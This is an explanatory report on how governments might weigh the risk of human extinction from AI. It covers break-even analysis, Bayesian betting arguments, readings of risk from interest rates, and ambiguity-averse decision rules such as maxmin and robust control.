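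Physicists at the European laboratory CERN thought the risk was at most 1 in 500 million a year, which would make the collider worth building. A Brookhaven team's main upper limit was 1 in 500,000, which means the collider might not be worth building. Parson notes that other inputs were just as easy to change, including the value of the research. Later theoretical work strengthened the case that the disaster was impossible, but researchers have no comparable theory of AI.

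Posner also considered machines more intelligent than people, but set them aside because he thought they were decades away. In 2007, Jason Matheny published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. According to Jones, both writers used the value of life to argue that society should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid such risks.

Parson's main criticism is that Posner compares total spending with the total expected loss, when a government needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. The right amount to spend is zero if nothing can reduce the risk, and may be far less than the expected loss if a cheap measure would eliminate it. Posner's test gives the best budget only if a 1% increase in spending always cuts the probability by 1%. Parson tolerates it as a rough guide when the two probabilities are very far apart.

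### Break-even analysis in government

American regulators use a similar method when they can't put a number on a benefit. They calculate how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost, then judge whether it is likely to be that large. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who formerly ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, tries to give this practice clearer rules.

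One of his examples, based on a real rule, is a regulation that costs $470 million a year and is meant to prevent rape in prisons. Officials could not predict how many rapes it would prevent, but they tentatively valued preventing one at $300,000 or more. At $300,000, the rule would have to prevent about 1,600 a year to justify its cost, or 1% of the 160,000 or more that took place. Officials thought it very likely to prevent more than that.

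Another rule required toilets big enough for wheelchair users. The Justice Department could not put a price on dignity or independence, so it divided the uncovered cost by the number of times disabled people would use the toilets. For rooms with doors that open outwards, the benefits would cover the cost if users valued them at just under 5 cents a visit. For rooms with doors that open inwards, the figure was about $2.20. Most people can judge whether safety and privacy in a toilet are worth 5 cents, even though they could not put an exact price on them.

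Sunstein thinks the method works best when officials can put a lower or upper limit on the benefit. When they can't, he suggests comparing the benefit with something that already has a price, such as the value of a statistical life. If that fails too, officials can still state the conditions under which the rule would be worth its cost. Suppose a rule to prevent financial crises costs $5 billion and a crisis would cost $1 trillion. The rule pays if it lowers the chance of a crisis by at least half a percentage point, but an official who has no idea whether it would do that still can't tell whether the rule is worth its cost. Sunstein accepts that in such cases break-even analysis mostly shows officials what information they are missing. AI extinction is much more like the financial crisis example than the toilet example, although the value of a statistical life at least helps to price the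 loss.

Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, also welcomed the method, provided that it did not replace efforts to measure benefits. In *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (2014), he worried that it might divert attention and money from that work. The same could happen with AI if a government treated a cutoff as a reason not to study the risk.

The method is part of Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance that tells federal agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of regulations. The version in force dates from 2003. OMB replaced it in 2023 but restored it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

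In passages that Sunstein quotes, OMB recommends break-even analysis when important benefits or costs are unquantified. It also recommends looking for "switch points", the values of an uncertain input at which the best choice changes, especially when officials know too little to run a simulation. Jones's cutoff is a switch point. However, OMB requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with effects above $1 billion a year, and wants a probability distribution whenever possible. A rule that slowed the most advanced AI could easily exceed that amount, and in that case officials could not satisfy the guidance by reporting only a cutoff.

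Agencies sometimes respond to uncertainty by dropping the estimate. In January 2026 the EPA said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it considered other methods, because the figures implied more certainty than the evidence supported. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), it would still estimate how far emissions would fall. Break-even analysis would let it also report how much each ton of emissions avoided would have to be worth for a rule's benefits to cover its costs.

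### The threshold for spending on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones gives a test for whether a country should spend anything on AI safety. It multiplies three numbers:

- the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, which is one half in his baseline;
- the number of years before the gamble takes place, which is 10;
- the value of the lives that the removable risk puts in danger, which is 60% of a year's GDP if the one-time risk is 1%.

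The product is 3, and some spending is worthwhile whenever it is above 1. Because the value of the lives in danger is proportional to the risk, the product falls to 1 when the risk is a third of 1%. This test is an approximation, and Jones's full equation gives the threshold of 0.24% mentioned earlier. Both thresholds lie between the median forecasts of the two groups in the 2022 tournament, which are about 0.05% for the superforecasters and 0.4% for the AI experts when converted from the period to 2100 to a single decade.

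This report's own check suggests that the threshold is too low on Jones's figures. His baseline budget is 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or about $134,000 per person, and it lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The budget seems to exceed the benefit because the draft's equation counts the cost of giving up consumption for one year, although the spending lasts for ten. If it counted all ten, spending would become worthwhile at a risk of about 2.5%, and the best budget at Jones's baseline risk of 1% would be zero. Neither group's figure for the next decade would then justify any spending.

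That result relies on Jones's guess about how well safety spending works. An economist can avoid the guess by solving for the effectiveness too. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $10 billion programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 3 in a million. That is about 0.6% of the risk superforecasters estimate for the next decade, or about 0.08% of the risk AI experts estimate. Jones's curve implies that $10 billion would remove only about 0.01% of the risk, but he has no data on this. Someone who knows the research may find it easier to judge whether $10 billion could remove 0.6% of the risk than to estimate the risk itself.

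### When a cutoff settles the decision

A cutoff settles the adoption decision when every credible estimate is on the same side of it. If γ is 2 and the AI would halve mortality, the cutoff is 29%. The group medians for extinction or permanent disempowerment described earlier ranged from 0.38% in the tournament to 25% at the 2026 summit on existential risk, all below the cutoff, which supports adoption. A planner who trusts any of these groups does not have to choose between them, but she still has to establish whether AI really would double the length of human life. She also has to dismiss the individuals who put the risk at 60% or more, which requires a judgement about whose estimates are credible.

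Without the medical benefit, the cutoff is 4.9%, between the 3% estimate from the tournament's AI experts and the 10% estimate from the latest survey of AI researchers. With γ at 3, the cutoff is 1.9%, and even the tournament's two groups would choose differently from each other. In both cases the cutoff is within the range of disputed estimates, and calculating it more precisely would not help.

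These comparisons are slightly biased against adopting the AI, because Jones's gamble takes place immediately. A disaster decades later does less harm, since people enjoy the growth in the meantime. Suppose instead that adoption brings a permanent, constant yearly risk δ. With γ at 2 and no change in mortality, welfare with the AI is 7/(0.02 + δ) − 1/(0.12 + δ). This equals 325 when δ is about 0.1% a year, or roughly 7.5% over the 78 years that the tournament covered. The AI experts' yearly rate of 0.04% is comfortably below that, and the summit's 0.4% is well above it.

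A planner who uses a cutoff needs to know less than one who uses a point estimate. If the one-time cutoff is 4.9%, she does not have to choose between estimates of 0.01% and 1%, which differ by a factor of a hundred, because both are below it. But she can't adopt the AI merely because the risk is probably below the cutoff. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. Her overall probability of extinction is 5.9%, so she should refuse. To adopt the AI, she would have to put the chance of a 50% risk below about 8%, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask what evidence anyone has for doing so.

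## The Bayesian reply that a probability cannot be avoided

The objection's second premise is that an input may guide public policy only if people other than the modeller can check its basis. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a measure of how strongly somebody believes something, think this asks too much. They argue that a planner relies on a probability whether she adopts the AI or refuses it. If she would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9% and she adopts the AI, she is acting as if the risk were below that, even if she never names a number. A government that refused to use uncheckable probabilities would therefore still be using one without stating it.

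### From beliefs to bets

In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring the strength of a belief by what a person is willing to do because of it (Ramsey, 1931). One of his examples is a walker at a crossroads who thinks he knows the right road but isn't sure, and who could cross a field to ask someone. Suppose the wrong road would add 40 minutes to his trip. If he would cross the field when asking takes 7 minutes, but not when it takes 9, he must put the chance of being wrong at about 8/40, or 20%. He is therefore about 80% sure of his road, though he may never have thought of a percentage. Ramsey believed that people make such bets all their lives. Anyone who goes to the station, for example, is betting that the train will run.

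The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory and gave its classic statement in 1937. He imagined a person naming a price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays out if some event happens. Suppose she names $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if an AI-assisted cyberattack blacks out a city this year, and $5 for a ticket that pays $100 if any cyberattack does so. A bookmaker sells her the first ticket and buys the second from her, so she is $5 down before anything happens.

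| What happens | She receives | She owes | Result, including the $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blackout | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| Blackout from an AI-assisted attack | $100 | $100 | −$5 |
| Blackout from an attack without AI | $0 | $100 | −$105 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a person is safe from one only if her betting prices follow the rules of probability. The prices here break the rule that a narrower event can't be more likely than a wider one that includes it. The medians in the 2023 survey of AI researchers broke the same rule, although different people answered each question.

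In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage replaced the bookmaker with axioms about preferences. One of them requires a person to be able to rank any two options. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires her to choose between two options without regard to circumstances in which they turn out equally good or bad. Savage introduced it with a businessman considering a property shortly before a presidential election. If he would buy it knowing the Democrat will win, and would also buy it knowing the Republican will win, he should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all the axioms acts as if she had exactly one probability for every event and chose the option with the highest expected utility.

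A wheel with 1,000 equal slots can be used to measure a person's probability that it will rain tomorrow. She chooses between a prize if it rains and the same prize if the wheel stops at a marked slot. If she chooses the rain when 48 slots are marked but the wheel when 50 are marked, her probability of rain is between 4.8% and 5%.

### Why state the number?

In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people should state the probabilities they act on as numbers, because words are too vague. Reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy are both very unlikely, but a space agency would want to know how different the two chances are. He also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the person giving it knows. He would say 50% for both a fair coin and a bent one, and people can ask him separately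 how much evidence he has.

Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than most others, but he still thinks a number is the best way to express their uncertainty. He gives a 20% probability that AI will destroy humanity before 2100. He cites the forecasting team Samotsvety as evidence that such numbers can be meaningful. When its members give events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen, and an oil trader who used their figures would do better than one who guessed. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number the chance of the event. But people can check Samotsvety's accuracy because many of its questions have been settled. No forecaster has a comparable record on extinction, so this argument supports a 17% chance of an impeachment much better than a 20% chance of extinction.

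Alexander also says that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. That figure depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she considers three possibilities (extinction, permanent loss of power and neither), the same reasoning puts extinction at one third. Alexander would reply that nobody is so ignorant, since everyone knows that most technologies have not destroyed the world. That is true, but people still have to judge how far AI resembles other technologies, which is what the forecasters disagreed about.

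Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2024. She thinks policymakers gain less from the exact extinction probability than from finding out what would change it. In her example, one person puts the risk at 1 in a million and another at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person would become much more worried because she had given such an attack only a 1% chance, while the second had given it an 80% chance and would only move to 10.2%.

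Hickman supposes that the first person would raise her estimate to 1 in 1,000, which contradicts her other numbers. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction after it, is 1 in 100,000, or ten times her original estimate of the whole risk. The attack could raise her estimate to 1 in 10,000 at most. The error supports Hickman's point about numbers, because nobody could have caught it if the two people had called the risk "very unlikely" and then said they were more worried.

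She also argues that changes in a crowd's forecast can warn officials. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their forecast was 45% on 28 January and reached 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. Officials could likewise learn from a rising forecast of AI extinction that people who follow the subject had become more worried, but they would have no outcome to show whether the worry was justified.

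Hickman points out that critics of these probabilities also make claims about the size of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. A reader of their essay objected similarly that anyone who thinks the forecasts are unreliable can't be confident about this claim either. Narayanan and Kapoor also use a number themselves. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because her estimate was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. These are fair criticisms of their wider position, but Narayanan and Kapoor could withdraw every such claim and still maintain that a government needs a checkable basis for restricting people.

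### What consistency leaves open

De Finetti's argument for a single number requires a person to buy and sell at the same price. Suppose she will pay at most $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and will sell one for at least $10. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from her, although her prices fit any probability from 1% to 10%. Most people who know little about an event would behave this way or refuse to bet. By 1929 Ramsey had also stopped treating probability as a psychological quantity. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treats it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. A person who doesn't act that way might therefore have no probability to measure.

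Savage's requirement that people can rank any two options causes a similar problem. A woman with little evidence about an event might prefer a prize on that event to a prize on 10 of the wheel's 1,000 slots, and prefer a prize on 100 slots to one on the event, but be unable to choose for any number in between. She isn't indifferent, because she still can't choose when a dollar is added to one of the prizes. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed how to do utility theory without this requirement, which he found hard to accept even as an ideal. In 1986 Truman Bewley built a theory of Knightian uncertainty without it, in which a person has a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

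If a planner's probabilities run from 1% to 10% and her cutoff is 4.9%, adopting is better at one end of the range and worse at the other, so she can't rank the two options. She still has to choose, and the Bayesian will say that her choice reveals what she believes. But because she can't rank the options, her choice reveals no more about her beliefs than a coin toss would.

*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, a blog post critical of the Bayesian approach, recommends making decisions differently, by proposing several options, inviting criticism of each and choosing the one that survives best. A Bayesian could always find a probability that fits the result, but this shows little, because a single decision to adopt fits every probability from zero to 4.9%. Savage's theorem requires one probability to fit all of a person's choices together, and many people's choices don't meet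 that requirement. In Ellsberg's urn experiment, no single probability fitted the choices that people made, including Savage's own.

Savage also assumed that a person can list every possible state of the world and what each option would lead to in each state. He acknowledged that this is impossible in ordinary life, even for planning a picnic or playing chess. He meant his theory for "small worlds", simplified problems that leave most things out. Jones's adoption choice is a small world with two states, one in which the AI is safe and one in which it kills everyone.

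Leaving a relevant fact out of the small world can reverse the advice. A planner who puts the risk at 10% refuses the AI, because adopting it gives expected welfare of 308 and refusing gives 325. But if refusing would lead a rival to build an equally productive AI with a 20% risk, and adopting hers would prevent this, the expected welfare from refusing falls to about 273, so she should adopt. Savage admitted that he could not give criteria for choosing a good small world, and thought the choice might depend on judgement and experience.

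Someone can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still hold a foolish probability. One planner can put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.01%, another at 20% and a third at 100%, all without inconsistency. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argue that a rational belief should also be reasonable given the evidence, and that the axioms don't help with this. They also point out that Savage derives beliefs from preferences, so a person can use his method to find her probability if she already knows which option she prefers. A planner usually wants the probability because she doesn't yet know which option to prefer. If the evidence doesn't favour any particular prior, they think it can be more rational to admit this than to pick one arbitrarily.

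Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies the same concern to forecasts based on thin evidence. He argues that a precise degree of belief is arbitrary in such cases, and that a person who must act need not have one. The planner whose evidence leaves her between 1% and 10% would adopt the AI if she wrote down 4% and refuse it if she wrote down 6%, but she knows nothing that favours one figure over the other.

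A Bayesian can answer that even an arbitrary number keeps decisions consistent over time. A government that uses a range of 1% to 10% might start a costly safety programme one year because the risk could be 10%, then cancel it half-finished the next because the risk could be 1%. With a single number, whether 4% or 6%, it would have either finished the programme or never started it. But a government using a range could also stay consistent by taking its earlier decisions into account, so this argument doesn't show that it needs a single probability.

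### Bets on extinction

Measuring a belief through bets is especially difficult when the event is human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings. A ticket that pays $100 after extinction is worthless even to someone who is sure extinction will happen. Betting on survival doesn't work either. Suppose a woman can choose between a ticket that pays $100 in 2100 if people survive and one that pays $100 in 2100 if the wheel stops at one of 990 marked slots out of 1,000. She can only spend the money if people survive, and in that case the first ticket always pays while the second pays 99% of the time. She should choose the first ticket even if she thinks extinction is almost certain. Someone using the wheel in the ordinary way would conclude that she put the risk below 1%.

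Savage's theory avoids this problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. Aumann objected to this assumption in a 1971 letter to Savage. He gave the example of a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man may value winning money more if she lives, because they could enjoy it together. If he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and money is worth twice as much to him if she does, he will bet as if her chance were two thirds.

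The adoption decision has the same difficulty, because it depends on how bad extinction is as well as how likely it is. A planner who adopts Jones's AI for 10% growth must think the one-time risk is below 4.9% if γ is 2, or below 1.9% if γ is 3. If she thinks losing everyone is twice as bad as Jones assumes, the 4.9% falls to about 2.4%. An observer would need to know her γ and how bad she thinks extinction is to infer from her decision what she believes about the risk.

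One workaround is to pay the winnings in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. This is equivalent to paying interest of 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky would have paid at most 2% a year had there been no danger, he should accept these terms only if he puts the chance of the world ending at 35% or more. If he would have paid 5.5% anyway, his acceptance is not evidence of his beliefs about AI. And if a bank would lend to him at 2%, he should borrow from the bank instead, regardless of his beliefs about AI, because he wouldn't have to repay either loan if the world ended.

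### Reading the risk from interest rates

If many people expected extinction and tried to borrow or stopped saving, the market interest rate itself would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this idea to look for expectations about AI in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. Adding a yearly extinction rate δ to the formula that climate economists use for the discount rate gives

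r = ρ + δ + γg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future for other reasons, and g is the growth rate of consumption. If the interest rate would otherwise be 2%, a yearly extinction risk of 1% raises it to about 3%. A promise of $100 in thirty years then falls in price from $55 to $41.

There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues describe a study in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy and led people to save more and spend more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both studies concern individual deaths, whereas extinction would leave no relatives or economy behind. The studies support the idea that people who expect extinction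 would save less, but they don't show how much interest rates would rise as a result.

Expected faster growth also raises interest rates, since people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, expected growth of 30% a year would raise the real rate to 31%. At the end of 2022 the ten-year rate in the United States was only 1.6%. In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low thirty- to fifty-year rates that either transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly wrong about it. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not reflected in interest rates.

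A low interest rate is much weaker evidence against extinction risk than against explosive growth. In the formula, a rate of 1.6% is consistent with an extinction risk of up to 1.6% a year, or about 15% over ten years, if people expect no growth and are otherwise perfectly patient. The smaller estimates would be impossible to detect. The tournament's AI experts gave the equivalent of 0.04% a year and the superforecasters 0.005%, and either would change the interest rate by far less than ordinary economic news does.

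A rise in interest rates would also be ambiguous. One extra percentage point could come from an extinction risk of 1% a year or, with γ at 2, from half a percentage point more growth. Uncertainty about growth lowers rates, because people save more to protect themselves against bad outcomes. AI might even lower rates while speeding up growth, by shifting wealth to people who own risky assets, so that the people who buy safe bonds expect to consume less. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero.

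Changes in interest rates when news arrives might work better than their level. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points in some cases, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

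In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either investors' yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.098 percentage points or their expected growth by about 0.049 percentage points. An "extreme outcome" could be extinction or a world so rich that nobody needs more money, because a bond payment would be worthless in either. The fall in yields therefore doesn't show that investors became less worried about extinction. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If each fall had been permanent, the 30 releases would have lowered the yearly probability by almost three percentage points, so it would have had to start at 3% or more.

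Comparing two assets that pay out on the same date can help a little. Extinction would make both worthless, so a rise in its probability should lower both prices in the same proportion. If one price falls relative to the other, investors must have changed their minds about something else as well. But if both fall in the same proportion, an economist still can't tell whether investors think extinction or unlimited wealth has become more likely. Andrews and Farboodi mention explanations that involve neither, such as investors expecting AI to improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They conclude that investors probably take transformative AI seriously, but that the data can't show which explanation is right.

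Even with a perfect reading of the market, an economist who used its figure for δ would be relying on the beliefs of bond investors. These investors have no more cases of extinction to learn from than forecasters do, and they would have little time to profit from predicting it correctly.

### What a government owes people who disagree

Suppose a government adopts the AI and a citizen asks why the government thinks the extinction risk is below 4.9%. The government can't justify that belief by saying its decision implies it. The implied probability describes what the government did, and would be the same whether ministers had studied the risk carefully or never thought about it. Ramsey similarly distinguished the "lesser logic" of consistency from the larger logic of finding out what is true.

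A person making a private decision doesn't have to answer the citizen's question. If she invests her savings in a company on a hunch, she bears most of the loss if she is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand doesn't cover companies either, because their decisions are private in the sense that no government makes them. But a company that releases a dangerous AI exposes everyone to the risk, including people who would have refused it.

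The best Bayesian answer to the second premise is that doing nothing also imposes a risk. If a government stops companies from releasing their models openly, it burdens the companies and their users. If it allows the releases and they carry a 1% chance of extinction, the expected number of American deaths is 3.4 million. People who think the risk is serious can reasonably reject allowing them, just as the companies can reasonably reject a ban. If governments may act only on probabilities that others can check, they also can't defend allowing the releases by saying that the risk is small enough.

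Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of justifying a probability estimate falls on the people who use it to argue for policies that restrict freedom. This is a claim about what a state may do to its citizens, and no theorem about consistent betting can refute it. Expected utility counts a death the same whether the government caused it or failed to prevent it, but many people think the difference matters. They can accept all of Savage's axioms for their own decisions and still want better reasons before a government restricts somebody else.

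The Bayesians show that a government can't avoid the issue by declining to name a number. Naming one would at least let people see what it was relying on and argue about it. But Alexander's own defence of probabilities implies that the government would also have to explain the evidence behind its number. He gives the same 0.001% chance that vaccines cause autism and that drinking monkey blood does, although he has dozens of good studies on the first and none on the second. He says that anyone who cares about this difference can ask about it, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Officials could show them the surveys and Carlsmith's six steps, which explain where a figure came from but not whether it is right. A citizen who doubts the figure might accept it as a reason to pay for safety research, but not as a reason to stop her from publishing a model.

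## Decision rules that use a range of probabilities

A government that can't defend either 4% or 6% as its extinction probability may find it easier to defend a range that includes both. Danial Lashkari, in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, put a version of this idea to Jones. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, admired the boldness of Jones's 2025 paper and urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data. But he asked whether the planner should be averse to ambiguity, and gave a formula for one who is. She chooses the action a that maximises

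the minimum, over all π in Π, of π(a) × u_EC(a) + (1 − π(a)) × u_N(a).

Here π(a) is the probability of an existential catastrophe if she takes action a, and Π is the set of probabilities she considers possible. The two u terms are welfare with and without a catastrophe. For each action, she finds the probability in Π that gives the worst result, then picks the action whose worst result is best. Lashkari did not work out how this would change Jones's answers.

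### The adoption decision with a range

In the adoption example, with γ at 2, welfare is 325 without the AI and 341.7 × (1 − δ) with it, so the cutoff is 4.9%. If the planner thinks the one-time extinction probability could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, adopting the AI gives expected welfare between 307.5 and 341.3, and refusing it gives 325 whatever the probability is.

Lashkari's formula is the maxmin rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived in 1989 from axioms weaker than Savage's. A maxmin planner compares 307.5 with 325 and refuses. The rule also explains the choices people made with Ellsberg's urn. A maxmin player assumes there are no black balls when she considers a bet on black, and no yellow balls when she considers a bet on red or yellow, so she prefers the bet with known chances in both choices.

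An optimist would look only at the best case, compare 341.3 with 325, and adopt. Most people are somewhere in between, and economists represent them with a weight w on the worst case:

w × worst result + (1 − w) × best result.

*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* chooses this rule because a planner can apply it without a probability for each point in the range. In *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a person is averse to ambiguity if the weight w is above one half and seeks it if w is below one half. With equal weights, adopting the AI scores 324.4, so the planner narrowly rejects it. She would adopt it if w were below 48%.

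Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the welfare a planner loses by not choosing what would have been best had she known the true probability. Her regret is at most 17.5 if she adopts the AI (when the probability is 10%) and at most 16.3 if she refuses it (when the probability is 0.1%), so she refuses. If the top of the range were 9%, her maximum regret from adopting would be 14.1 and she would adopt. In this example the regret rule always agrees with equal weighting, because adopting has the larger maximum regret exactly when the average of its best and worst results is below 325.

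The regret rule leads to stranger advice if the planner may choose at random. Adopting the AI with a probability of 48% would cut her largest expected regret to about 8.4, so a lottery is better under this rule than choosing either option outright. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of how economists turn data into policy advice, also warns that regret is hard to interpret concretely. One interpretation is the compensation a policymaker might have to pay for choosing wrongly, but after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

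Bewley's planner changes course only if the alternative is better under every probability in her range. Adopting the AI is better if the probability of extinction is 0.1% and worse if it is 10%, so she keeps the status quo. This means she refuses the AI if nobody has built it, but leaves it on if companies are already running it. Her choice therefore depends on what counts as the status quo, which is hard to define when companies release a more capable system every few months. It could mean today's systems or today's rate of progress.

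Without a status quo, the comparison may not determine which option to choose. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi that permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. In this case, the rule permits both options.

The table shows how the advice changes when the top of the range falls.

| Rule | 0.1% to 10% | 0.1% to 9% | 0.1% to 4% |
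|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | refuse | refuse | adopt |
| Equal weight on best and worst | refuse | adopt | adopt |
| Minimax regret (no lottery) | refuse | adopt | adopt |
| Best case only | adopt | adopt | adopt |
| Bewley, AI not yet in use | refuse | refuse | adopt |
| Bewley, AI already in use | adopt | adopt | adopt |

### Smooth ambiguity and robust control

The rules in the table depend only on the two ends of the range. In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule called smooth ambiguity that also uses the values in between. The planner gives each possible value of δ a probability and calculates expected welfare at each value. She then averages a function φ of these results, which gives bad results more weight than good ones. Suppose she thinks δ is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9%. Expected welfare from adopting is 326.1, so a planner who only cared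 about the average would adopt. If φ(x) is −e^(−x/50), adopting is worth the same to her as a guaranteed 323.8, and she refuses. If φ(x) is −e^(−x/200), it is worth 325.5 and she adopts. Her advice no longer depends on one extreme value, but she needs a probability for each possible value of δ and a figure for how much she dislikes ambiguity, whereas Jones's model needs only one extinction probability.

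Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent are also concerned that the planner's whole model might be wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains the difference. Under ambiguity, a person doesn't know which probability in her set is correct but assumes that one of them is. Under misspecification, the truth may lie outside the set. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, address this with ideas from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs machines to work even if the engineer's model of them is slightly wrong. The planner starts with her best estimate, δ, and imagines an opponent who replaces it with a worse one, q. She scores adoption by the lowest value the opponent can achieve for

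(1 − q) × 341.7 + θ × [q ln(q/δ) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − δ))].

The term in square brackets measures how far q is from δ, and θ sets how large the opponent's penalty is for that distance. If δ is 1% and θ is 200, the opponent chooses 5.3%, adoption scores 332.8, and the planner adopts. If θ is 100, the opponent chooses 23.5%, adoption scores 315.8, and the planner refuses. Economists often choose θ so that the available data could not easily distinguish the opponent's model from the planner's. That works for inflation or share prices, where new data arrive constantly. But no human extinction has ever happened, so the data can hardly distinguish 1% from 23.5%, and this method gives almost no guidance on which θ to choose.

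### What the planner still has to guess

All these rules still require an unmeasured number, whether it is the ends of the range, the weight on the worst case, or θ. In the adoption example, a maxmin planner makes the same choice as an ordinary planner who is sure that δ is 10%. A planner who weights the best and worst cases equally acts as if δ were 5.05%, the midpoint of the range. A citizen who would reject 5.05% as an estimate has no better reason to accept it as the midpoint of two other estimates. The choice can also depend heavily on the top of the range. With equal weights, the planner adopts if the top is 9.6% and refuses if it is 9.7%, a difference that no evidence about AI could establish.

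She could take the ends of the range from published forecasts, but she would have to decide whose forecasts to include. The 2022 tournament's medians, 0.38% and 3%, are both below the cutoff, so with those as the ends she would adopt under every rule in the table. If she also includes the 10% median from the latest survey of AI researchers, the maxmin and equal-weight planners both refuse. If she includes individuals' forecasts, Yampolskiy's 99% is enough to make the maxmin planner refuse, however many other forecasters say 0.1%.

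Lashkari's question was about safety spending, where caution raises the budget if the planner is unsure how large the risk is, but lowers it if she is unsure how much spending would reduce the risk. On Jones's figures, a planner who thinks the risk without spending is between 0.5% and 2% always does worst at 2%, so the maxmin rule leads her to spend 23.2% of GDP. If she is instead sure that the risk is 1%, but thinks spending could remove anywhere from a fifth to four fifths of it, the worst case is a fifth, and she spends only 5.9%. If she can't rule out that safety research achieves nothing, she spends nothing, however high the risk. Under minimax regret, she would still spend something if safety spending might be very effective, because she would regret having spent nothing if it turned out to be.

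The best argument for using a range is that it is a weaker claim than a single number. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) quotes the philosopher James Joyce's principle that our beliefs should be no "more definitive or unambiguous than the evidence we have for them". A government that says the risk is between 0.1% and 4% can be right whether the true figure is 0.5% or 3%, and a critic has to argue for a figure outside the range to disagree. In the adoption example, the whole range is below the cutoff, so the government doesn't have to choose a decision rule. When the range includes the cutoff, the government has to explain why it chose its rule as well as why the range ends where it does, and a citizen who thinks the risk could be 20% may object that the range excludes that figure.

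Others think the government should give a probability anyway. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, calls "deep uncertainty", in which nobody can give numerical probabilities, an incoherent idea in practical policymaking. He argues, as Bayesians do, that decisions imply probabilities. His proposed guidance would require agencies to calculate the costs and benefits of policies on catastrophic risks, but also to justify those policies in words, because he distrusts calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

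### When to plan for the worst case

A simpler rule, maximin, ignores probabilities. A regulator who follows it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Jones's model, only adopting the AI could kill everyone, so she refuses it even if the extinction probability is one in a billion. A maxmin planner, who compares the worst expected result of each option, would adopt the AI if the top of her range of extinction probabilities were one in a billion.

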